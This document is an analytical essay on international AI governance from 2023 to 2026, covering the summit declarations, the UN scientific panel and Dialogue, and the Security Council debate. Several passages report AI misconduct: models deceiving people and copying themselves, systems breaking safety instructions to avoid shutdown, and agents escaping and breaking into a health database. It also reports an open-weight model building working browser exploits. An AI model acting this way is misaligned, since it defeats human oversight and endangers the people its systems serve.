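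The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is the only one of these efforts that exists to keep the two communities in contact beyond any single campaign. Russell leads it, and it held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. It published Roytburg and Miller in its proceedings in July 2026, although they had criticised it for sorting safety and ethics papers into separate tracks. They want it to run sessions that accept only papers written jointly by technical and social scientists, with reviewers from both fields. They also propose shared benchmarks, which a model would pass only if it both resisted attempts to get round its safeguards and treated different groups fairly. These proposals are modest, but a treaty's inspectors would need tests of this sort, which will have to be designed outside summits.

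When world leaders discussed AI at the United Nations in September 2026, Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, one of the most active campaign groups, in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. He demanded that every country license AI systems before companies develop or release them, hold companies and their executives liable, halt work on AI that improves itself, and shut companies that fail basic safety requirements out of its market. He called capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI, "welcome", but did not include it in his demands. A government that has few AI companies to license, and whose clinics cannot afford the computers to run a model, would gain very little from those four demands.

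## What governments signed, from Bletchley in 2023 to New Delhi in 2026

Since 2023, governments have tried to write a text that suits both countries that fear frontier AI and those worried about missing out on it. They published a declaration at each of four summits, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The number of signatories, including international bodies, grew from 29 to 92, while catastrophic risk, the reason for the first summit, disappeared from the texts. All four declarations are political and impose no legal duties on those who signed.

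### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain convened the first summit in November 2023 to discuss frontier AI. It capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intentional or not. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The summit's main achievement was probably getting both the United States and China to sign.

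The signatories promised to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. They also promised to build policies based on risk, but each country could do this in its own way, and they left open whether to limit the danger. They called fairness, bias, privacy and human rights important too, and welcomed policies that could help developing countries build up their AI capacity. The text mentions climate and clean energy only as problems that AI might help to solve, and does not mention the electricity and water that AI itself uses.

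Six months later, South Korea and Britain held the second summit in Seoul. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), as published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, includes a short declaration by the leaders of ten countries and the EU and a longer statement by ministers from 27 countries and the EU, neither of which China signed.

The ministers described severe risk more exactly than anyone did at the other summits. They included models that could meaningfully help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds, meaning the levels at which such risks would be severe without safeguards. Their "ambition" was to produce proposals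 before the next summit, in France.

Such a threshold might apply to the model that runs the imported health adviser. Suppose tests showed that a novice could complete some steps towards growing a pathogen with the model but not with a textbook. The model would then cross the threshold, and the company would have to show that its safeguards worked before selling the adviser to any ministry.

Sixteen companies went further than the ministers in Seoul, promising to publish their own risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. But each company chooses its thresholds, so a careless one can keep the promise easily by setting them high.

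The Seoul ministers also wanted to make AI resources easier to get for small businesses, universities and individuals, and to help developing countries design AI as well as use it. They encouraged developers to consider their energy and resource consumption. The May 2024 text therefore covered access and sustainability as well as severe risk, on which it had a fairly detailed passage.

### Paris, and two refusals

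France invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries to its AI summit in February 2025. CSIS says the tone deliberately shifted from risk to optimism, and notes that the French government announced more than €109 billion of investment in AI. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI with the first list of signatories: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS later counted 61.

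The signatories put access first among their priorities. Some of them launched a platform to support public-interest AI with data, compute, training and money. They welcomed the International Energy Agency's observatory of AI's energy use and said a summit had discussed AI and energy for the first time. On risk, they praised Bletchley and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments made there and promised to keep working on threats to "information integrity". The text they signed does not include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then.

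The United States and Britain refused to sign. The Law Gazette reported that the American government declined to give its reasons. According to CSIS, the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance warned in a speech at the summit that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Newsday, 2025).

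Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, was more open a year later. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that become excuses for centralised bureaucracy. Given his position, this is good evidence of what the administration thought, though he was not explaining the refusal in Paris.

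Britain gave quite different reasons for not signing. Twycross (2025), a minister writing to a member of the House of Lords, said that the government agreed with much of the declaration but found too little practical clarity about global governance and too little on the harder questions of national security. Sustainability does not seem to have been an obstacle. Britain signed a separate agreement on it in Paris, and the French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) lists the British government among ten that supported a new coalition on AI's environmental effects.

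The prime minister's spokesman denied that Britain was following the United States. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The official explanation became even harder to accept in 2026, when Britain signed the New Delhi declaration, which is no clearer about global governance and has nothing on national security. This time the United States signed too. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Britain had been avoiding a disagreement with Washington.

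If Britain and the United States meant what they said, no small amendment could have satisfied both, because clearer rules on global governance would have met Britain's objection but strengthened the American one.

### The complaint and the reply

Many safety researchers thought the Paris summit had wasted a year in which models had become much more capable. The Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted the next one to deal with AI's risks, its economic effects and the need for democracies to stay ahead. CSIS found plenty of discussion of loss of control at side events but almost none on the main stage. Many of the companies that had made promises in Seoul had kept them, but they used the stage to show new products. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

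The best evidence for the complaint is the missing work on thresholds. Ministers had set themselves a specific task with a deadline, but the leaders' statement in Paris contains no proposals, new deadline or explanation.

The hosts and many governments in the Global South answered that the earlier summits had left out most of the world. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries to sign at Bletchley. António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, said that power over AI sat "in the hands of a few" while most developing nations were "left out in the cold". President Macron wanted "fair and open access" for the whole planet. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by researchers who attended the New Delhi summit, attributes the shift away from safety partly to a fear in much of the world that cost, regulation or unsuitable products will shut people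 out of AI.

This is a strong case for putting access on the agenda. A government without a frontier company has little to decide in a meeting about thresholds, and it may reasonably suspect that the countries setting them will also decide who can buy the technology. But the reply gives no reason why risk had to be dropped. An engineered pathogen would reach countries that have no frontier laboratory, including some with the fewest hospital beds. The ministers in Seoul had also included both subjects.

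Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, as saying that companies develop frontier systems almost entirely in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, so nobody really needs the rest of the world to weigh in. An agreement on access would be pointless without the countries that lack it, so his argument applies less to access than it may to decisions about how to train a model.

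### New Delhi

India opened the fourth summit to the public in February 2026, and 300,000 people came. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers of the summit's declaration: 90 countries, the EU and a United Nations agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Earlier totals were lower because governments kept joining after the summit. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 88 endorsers on 21 February and 91 three days later.

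The list includes the United States, Britain and China, as well as Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. It includes twelve African countries, but not Nigeria or South Africa, which had both signed in Paris. China endorsed the text although it had almost no delegation at the summit, which fell in the week of the Chinese New Year.

Governments had settled the wording before the summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that circulated among EU member states on 10 February, is almost identical to the final version.

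The declaration covers seven subjects, including skills, science, access and energy efficiency. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, while "safety", "risk" and "human rights" never appear. In most sections the signatories "take note of" another document, which in diplomatic language means they acknowledge it without promising to follow it.

On access, the signatories take note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to promote access to "foundational AI resources". The declaration names no sum of money, no amount of compute and no country that will supply either, so a health ministry could not claim anything under it. On sustainability, the signatories recognise AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources, and point to voluntary principles on efficiency. Stix and Maas warned against this kind of vague agreement.

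The Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts all refer to human rights, and their signatories also raised privacy, bias or gender equality. In New Delhi, these founding concerns of AI ethics disappeared along with catastrophic risk. Brookings researchers called the summit more of a trade show than a policy conference, and the promotion of AI, rather than the equity agenda, seems to have crowded out both safety and ethics. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer and civil liberties activist, told Perrigo that she was still waiting for a discussion of lost jobs, power supplies and the effect on artists.

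Others saw value in the change. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, liked the summit's motto, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and thought no credible Western summit would have adopted it. AI companies also made voluntary commitments to share data on how people use AI and to improve their systems in under-represented languages. Perrigo noted that the commitments did not overtly mention the earlier attempts to coordinate action on risk. Still, better performance in those languages would fix one of the health adviser's most likely faults.

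The American offer was more concrete than the declaration. Kratsios said "we totally reject global governance of AI" and argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and isolates developing countries. He then announced programmes to help those countries pay for American AI, including a new World Bank fund, and said technically skilled Peace Corps volunteers would help them use it. He also promised that American open-source models would let countries adapt AI to their own languages. The health ministry might get a working adviser sooner this way than through any declaration, but it would be a customer whose access depended on American policy and its own budget.

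Brookings' researchers took the American signature as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while it opposes binding rules and new international bodies. They also found that some safety work had continued under other names. The American safety institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still convened the international network of such institutes that governments had agreed in Seoul to build.

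### The texts that began with rights and development

Governments were also writing about AI in forums that included many more countries than the summits. In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Under this non-binding text, nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, people should make the final decision where the effects would be hard to reverse, and governments and businesses should assess AI's carbon footprint, its energy use and the effects of mining its raw materials. The United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time and rejoined in 2023.

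The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the first, in March, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. It calls on governments to help close the digital divide and to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. It does not cover military uses. China led the second, in July, on helping developing countries build up their own AI capacity. It also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase that China could cite against American controls on the export of advanced chips. The United States and China nevertheless supported each other's resolutions.

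In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broader agreement on digital technology. They promised to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and asked the UN Secretary-General for ideas on voluntary funding for AI in developing countries. The UN General Assembly later created the panel and the dialogue.

Much of this material would be familiar to an ethics researcher, but it includes little on safety researchers' concerns about losing control of advanced systems or about weapons that AI might help someone build. Broadly, until 2024, almost every government could discuss rights and development at the United Nations, while a selected group of governments discussed catastrophic risks at the summits.

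### A report that covers both kinds of harm

Participants at the Bletchley summit also commissioned a "State of the Science" report from Yoshua Bengio, a minister told the UK Parliament. It became the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit, the first full edition before Paris, and the second in February 2026, before New Delhi. For the second edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated an adviser, and more than 100 experts contributed. The experts had full control over the content, according to Bengio and colleagues, and did not recommend policies.

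Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into three groups by how the harm comes about. They give 26 pages to malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, 13 to malfunctions, and 12 to systemic risks, which arise from the wide use of AI even when it works properly. Eight of the 13 pages on malfunctions cover loss of control, the danger that people most associate with AI safety, so it gets less space than systemic risks.

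However, the experts covered only two systemic harms, the effects on jobs and on human autonomy. The data on jobs were mixed as of early 2026. Inside Privacy, a legal news site, summarises the findings as less demand for writing and translation, more demand for some technical skills, no significant effect on total employment and possible harm to junior workers in exposed occupations. On autonomy, the experts considered whether people lose skills that they hand over to AI. In the clinic, this would mean asking whether a nurse can still make a diagnosis when the AI adviser is offline.

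The evidence on loss of control is of a different kind. Bengio and colleagues report early signs of the relevant behaviour in current systems, but experts disagree widely about how likely the scenario is, as ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted in its summary. Placing the two subjects side by side lets a reader compare how well researchers understand each, but a government cannot decide from that comparison which to deal with first.

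The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report dropped the earlier sections on environmental impact, the gap between countries in AI research, and the concentration of the market in a few companies. A treaty about access and sustainability would most need shared evidence on these subjects. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions the report, although Bengio presented it in New Delhi.

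### Weak from the start

In the table, a commitment is something the signatories said they would do themselves and that an outsider could later check. An aspiration is a goal they welcomed, encouraged or recognised. The labels depend on what a statement promises, not on its verb. For example, the Seoul ministers wrote that they were "committed" to making AI resources easier to get, but this counts as an aspiration because they named no step that anyone could check.

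| Summit | Signatories | Catastrophic risk | Access | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Commitment: support an international network of safety research | Aspiration: help developing countries build capacity | Absent |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU; not China | Commitment: work on thresholds for severe risk, with proposals before Paris | Aspiration: easier access to AI resources, more training | Aspiration: developers should consider energy and resource use |
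| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission at first; not the US or UK | Absent | Commitment, by founding members only: a platform for public-interest AI | Aspiration: more research and discussion, an energy observatory |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | Absent | Aspiration: a voluntary charter | Aspiration: voluntary principles on efficiency |

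Only three of the twelve entries are commitments, and none would prevent anyone from building or using an AI system. Two concern research and proposals, and the third binds only the countries that chose to found the platform. No commitment covers sustainability. The Bletchley summit had the narrowest agenda and a short guest list, but its signatories still agreed on little more than studying the problem together.

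Only the New Delhi declaration seems to fit well with the idea that governments gave up precision to reach a broader agreement. It has the most signatories and contains no commitments. The Seoul ministers covered more subjects than the Bletchley signatories, with almost as many countries, and made a more exact promise about risk, although China's absence may have made this easier. UNESCO's Recommendation and the General Assembly's resolutions are more specific than the New Delhi declaration and involved more than twice as many countries.

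The change in American policy probably explains more. In 2024 the United States sponsored a resolution with a clause on human rights that every member of the United Nations could accept. By 2026 it rejected global governance and regarded equity and climate as obsessions, so India could get an American signature only on a text that required almost nothing. Four summits are too few to separate the effect of American policy from those of a longer guest list and hosts who wanted investment. But the commitments were already weak before these changes. After Seoul, governments mainly dropped subjects from the texts: first the thresholds for severe risk, and then, in New Delhi, human rights and any mention of safety.

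## The United Nations and the great powers, August 2025 to December 2026

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting open to every member state. They were set up to discuss nearly all the subjects that the summit hosts were dropping from their texts, but neither can make rules. At the first meeting each bloc had to state its own position instead of signing somebody else's, which makes the disagreements much easier to see. In September 2026 the Security Council discussed the danger of losing control of AI, and the United States and China took opposite positions.

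### Resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or Resolution 79/325, gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair, currently Yoshua Bengio of Canada, comes from a developed country, and the other, currently Maria Ressa of the Philippines, comes from a developing one. Eight of the first 40 members, or a fifth, come from African countries, whereas African countries made up about a tenth of those that signed at Bletchley.

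The panel must give the Assembly a summary report each year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its members may describe a danger and say how good the evidence is, but they may not tell governments what to do. Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

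The yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York. The Assembly gave it seven subjects, including safe AI systems, gaps in countries' capacity, human rights, human oversight and open models. Delegates can discuss catastrophic risk under "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The list leaves out AI's energy and water use, although delegates can raise it under the UN's development goals.

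The Assembly also kept both bodies out of military matters. The panel took this to exclude chemical and biological misuse that concerns the military, so it can study a novice who uses a model to grow a pathogen, but not an army laboratory that does the same.

Two diplomats with no role on the panel co-chair each Dialogue and write a summary of it. In 2027 the co-chairs must also get governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the 2024 Global Digital Compact. The Assembly may use the same review to decide whether the panel or the Dialogue continues. It gave them no new budget, so both depend on existing UN staff and voluntary donations.

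### What the scientific panel connected

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Dialogue. The panel treats catastrophe as a serious possibility, though the evidence is uneven. It warns that AI's abilities are improving faster than methods of managing the risks, and that nobody has a reliable way to keep highly autonomous systems under control. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

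The evidence is strongest on cyberattacks. The best score on CyberGym, a test in which AI agents reproduce known flaws in real software, rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. An attacker could have used the same ability to break in. The panel is more cautious about biological weapons. It finds that AI is lowering the expertise someone would need, but considers the extent of the risk poorly understood.

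Three of the eight sections in the panel's main evidence review concern inequality. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%. The panel argues that access to AI is not enough, because a country that relies on foreign models and data centres may lose practical control over standards and safeguards. The health ministry with the imported adviser faces this risk.

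The panel also reports serious medical errors in machine translation for Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Smallpox has been translated as syphilis, and patients have been told that they had received intravenous insecticides when the original said antibiotics.

The environment gets one bullet point in the findings and an entry in the list of evidence gaps. The panel says that AI's energy and water use, emissions, demand for critical minerals and hardware waste are all growing, and that the harm falls disproportionately on the Global South. It gives no figures, partly because there is no standard way to measure and report these effects over the whole life of an AI system. The panel plans a separate brief on the subject.

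The panel connects catastrophic harm with inequality. Poorer countries are more exposed to misuse because they have fewer resources to withstand it. Models also give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training text than in English, so an English safety test could badly overstate how safe a health adviser is for Tigrinya speakers. The panel also sees a conflict over open-weight models, which let a country keep sensitive data at home but leave developers almost no way to prevent misuse. It wants people to find ways to prevent that misuse as these models approach dangerous capabilities.

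The links to the environment are much weaker. The panel notes that sharing models can reduce AI's total environmental impact, presumably because fewer developers then train their own from scratch. It also recommends better access to computing power around the world. It does not estimate how much electricity that would take or whose grid would supply it, so governments will need better evidence to weigh access against emissions.

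### The Geneva Dialogue

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They had spent six months preparing, and the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. One explanation is that governments, unlike campaigners or scientists, have to find the computers and engineers for their own hospitals.

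Secretary-General António Guterres came closest to covering everything. He proposed a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access for developing countries and a rule that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. He also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, although the Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI. He could not commit any government to these proposals.

In a statement delivered by Uruguay, the Group of 77 and China called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" (Group of 77, 2026). They argued that developing countries would not benefit automatically, and that rules would fail if only the countries with the most advanced technology wrote them. They therefore asked for capacity-building to be a permanent part of international cooperation, and to include technology transfer and support for universities and regulators as well as training courses. They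 also wanted finance, though only voluntary finance, and respect for each country's sovereignty and "policy space", its freedom to choose its own policies.

In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, warned that its members could become dependent on foreign AI, some of it trained on their own national data.

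The Group of 77 also endorsed human oversight, environmentally responsible AI and safeguards against bias and discrimination, provided countries get practical help to apply them, but it did not mention human rights.

The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes an approach "grounded in international human rights law", with individuals and their dignity at the centre. The EU's representative raised harms including attacks on power grids, the exploitation of children, AI's growing use of energy and water, and the loss of income for artists and journalists. He feared a race to the bottom in which countries pursue technical advances whatever the consequences. The EU also has a commercial reason for its position, since it believes people will not adopt AI they don't trust.

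The EU offered other countries its experience of writing rules. It announced new computing centres for Europe but no money or computing power for anyone else. Tanner and colleagues note that it had also recently postponed its own law's requirements for high-risk AI systems by 16 months. A poorer government might therefore reasonably ask how committed Europeans are to their own rules.

*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, compares the statements and finds no reference to human rights in those of Türkiye or Japan either, whereas Australia and Uruguay both grounded their approach in human rights law. Uruguay did so just after reading out the Group of 77's text, so the group's silence on human rights seems to reflect what its many members could agree on, and it doesn't show that each of them objects to the idea. Japan's silence suggests that the division doesn't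 simply follow wealth. The article identifies access to technology as the meeting's recurring theme and the one most likely to produce commitments.

### Rights of persons, development of states

In their Geneva statements, the EU and the Group of 77 asked for different kinds of equity. The EU mainly asked for individual rights, such as a patient's right to privacy or equal treatment. People hold these rights chiefly against their own government, which is also supposed to protect them from companies. The Group of 77 asked for national development, a claim that poorer countries make on richer ones and on the companies based there.

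A government could satisfy either demand without the other. If the health ministry received an open-weight model, the computers to run it and a team of trained engineers, it would have what the Group of 77 asked for. But officials could still search patients' messages for signs of political dissent, and the patients might have no court to complain to. Or the country could protect patients' rights with a law that lets them refuse the adviser, see their data and challenge mistakes, but the foreign company could still double its price or withdraw the service.

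The remedies also differ. Protecting rights requires courts, regulators and audits, while development requires money, hardware and training. These remedies can conflict, for example if a donor supplies computing power only to governments with a good record on surveillance. The donor would see this condition as protection for patients, but the recipient might see it as an attack on its sovereignty.

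Some governments probably avoid discussing human rights because AI makes it cheaper to watch their citizens. Others have a better reason for caution. Rich countries could use human rights as an excuse to withhold technology, or offer declarations about rights instead of data centres because declarations cost less.

The two demands overlap. A Tigrinya speaker who gets the wrong medicine suffers both from a product that serves her language badly and from her country's inability to correct it. In 1986 the General Assembly declared development a human right, and its 2025 resolution on AI includes both subjects. But a treaty that promised "equity" would still have to specify who owes what to whom. On this point, AI ethics researchers, who began with discrimination against individuals, are often closer to the EU than to the governments of the Global South. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group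 of 41 countries, is also closer to the EU. It asked for AI governance anchored in human rights law, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*.

The Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, included both demands in the summary they published on 8 September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a notice from the UN's office for digital technology, gives the four areas where they saw governments and others starting to agree:

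- AI holds great promise for development, but people must weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Countries remain divided by computing power, data and skills, and closing these gaps needs sustained investment.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

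These are the co-chairs' own observations, so no government has to accept them. None of the four covers loss of control or AI's use of energy and water. The second and third cover both development and rights, but not what to do when the two conflict.

The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies child protection as a prominent theme in the summary. In June, leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had also called for safer online services for minors. Governments with very different views of human rights can support such measures, so child protection looks like a good candidate for an incompletely theorized agreement. The centre, part of New York University, also notes that including everyone gives the UN process its legitimacy but makes substantial agreement harder.

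### Washington and Beijing

The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, rather than a minister to Geneva. She spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. The American government fears that international bodies would slow its companies down and turn concern about risk into central control, as Michael Kratsios had argued in New Delhi. At home, an executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain new models before release, but this is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out compulsory licences. Since the government will not license AI companies itself, it is unlikely to let an international body do so.

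Serious arguments support the American position. Rivals might sign an agreement and then secretly break it, a large organisation could take years to update rules for a technology that changes in months, and governments that censor their citizens would have a vote. The United States also has the most to lose, because safety rules would restrict its companies first and it would presumably be asked to contribute the most under an agreement on access. It still cooperates with countries it chooses. In June it issued a joint statement with 34 others on a pro-growth approach to AI. It also leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply of chips and rare earths, which had 24 signatories by then.

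China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance. In remarks published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026), Ambassador Jia Guide put capacity-building at the centre and defended every country's right to choose AI products without taking sides. Many developing countries want this, and China can fairly say that it takes their complaint about exclusion seriously. The position also suits Chinese companies, which would gain customers if other countries ignored American pressure.

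China is also setting up its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Both powers have therefore formed groups in which they have more influence than in the General Assembly. China presents its group as part of a wider system of global governance, but the United States does not want such a system.

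### September in New York

Heads of government mentioned AI in 128 of their 194 speeches to the General Assembly in September 2026, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Guterres had just named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as three existential threats. These roughly match the aims of safety, sustainability and access, although AI's own emissions are only a small part of the climate crisis.

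The July escape of OpenAI's agents and the intrusion into an Australian health database had alarmed many governments. Finland and Norway led a declaration on keeping AI under human control. Like the summit texts, it is not binding, but it gave smaller countries a way to put loss of control back on the agenda without waiting for the United States or China.

France held the presidency of the Security Council that month and called a meeting on frontier AI for 23 September. The Council deals with threats to international peace, so France had to explain why AI belonged there. It argued that AI gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise that they could use to do harm. The Council had debated AI before, but the Center on International Cooperation describes this meeting as the Council's first specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems.

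Bengio and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, addressed the Council. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control. The table draws mainly on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The licensing proposal comes from Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). The two governments' positions come from the Center on International Cooperation and from The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

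| Speaker | What they asked for |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Cooperation against catastrophic misuse, concentrated power and loss of control; a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design; licensing of frontier AI |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast, accurate reporting of incidents; secure channels for sharing news of threats |
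| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; systems that let states evaluate frontier AI and verify what others are doing |
| United States | Dialogue, but no international controls and no drift "toward global governance" |
| China | Shared global governance |

Altman also said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. That is a stricter standard than anything governments agreed at the summits, but much depends on who judges the evidence. If the company does, the principle is a promise much like the ones made in Seoul. Under Bengio's licensing proposal, a public authority would decide.

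Amodei's approach is more modest. Most governments have already renounced biological weapons, so they would give up little by signing a ban on using AI to make such weapons. The ban would add something only if states could check compliance, which explains why he paired it with verification.

The American position is clearer than the Chinese one. China can call for global governance without saying which inspections of its own laboratories it would accept, because nobody is likely to ask soon while the United States is opposed. Both countries have a veto, so the Security Council cannot impose rules on either.

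The UN has also divided the subject between its bodies. The Security Council can discuss AI as a threat to peace but is not responsible for development, while the Dialogue can discuss development and human rights but not military AI. Governments wanting to trade safety duties for access to technology would therefore have no single UN forum to negotiate the whole deal.

### A narrow deal on incidents

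Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held talks on notifying each other about AI incidents, and the Center on International Cooperation calls the outcome a narrow deal. Notification is easier to accept than most proposals because neither country has to limit its research or submit to an international body. Both countries also have a reason to want it, since a prompt message could prevent retaliation for an accident. For example, if an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack unless Washington told them otherwise.

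Bengio and Altman had also asked the Security Council for incident reporting, so on this one measure the two rival governments, a leading safety researcher and a frontier company all want something similar. Ethics researchers should also find the reports useful as evidence. But these groups might count different events as incidents. Almost any definition would include an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network, but some might leave out an AI health adviser that gives wrong doses in a minority language for a year, even if it hurt more people.

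A deal between two governments also leaves out everyone else. Australia would have no right to a warning under it, even though an agent got into one of its databases. A wider system would need the common definition that Bengio asked for. Some of the material already exists in the public records of AI incidents that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep.

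### What comes next

On 16 October the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams, the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Jihoon Cha, the ambassador of South Korea, as co-chairs of the second Dialogue. As of December 2026, governments still had to negotiate the common understandings that the 2025 resolution calls for. Guterres leaves office at the end of the month, so a new Secretary-General will oversee that work.

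The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The panel will present its first comprehensive report in 2027 to inform the Dialogue, according to the United Nations (2026). The Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact in its following session, which opens in September 2027.

The two days of meetings in May will not produce a treaty, and the resolution does not ask for one. But the common understandings could show whether governments are willing to put loss of control, finance for poorer countries and human rights into a single negotiated text. The first co-chairs did not list loss of control among the areas of agreement, though they listed investment and human rights and needed no government's consent for their summary. In 2027 the United States can object to the finance provisions, some governments to the human rights provisions, and others to any text that treats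 frontier risk as more urgent than development.

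## Where safety, access and sustainability help or obstruct one another

Once governments set specific duties on catastrophic risk, access and sustainability, a measure that serves one aim may help or hinder the other two. Some of these effects depend on things researchers have measured, such as how quickly other developers catch up with a dangerous model.

### Open weights and the length of a head start

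Safety and access conflict most directly over open-weight models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, describes the benefits and risks of releasing weights. An organisation that downloads the weights can keep its data private, adapt the model, pay only for computing power and rely on a version that the developer cannot change or withdraw. Some safety research, including some of the institute's own, also needs the weights. But after releasing them, a developer can no longer monitor users, ban those who misuse the model, repair weak safeguards or recall the model.

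The clearest evidence of the danger comes from cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on security fixes for Firefox, a browser used by more than 200 million people. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

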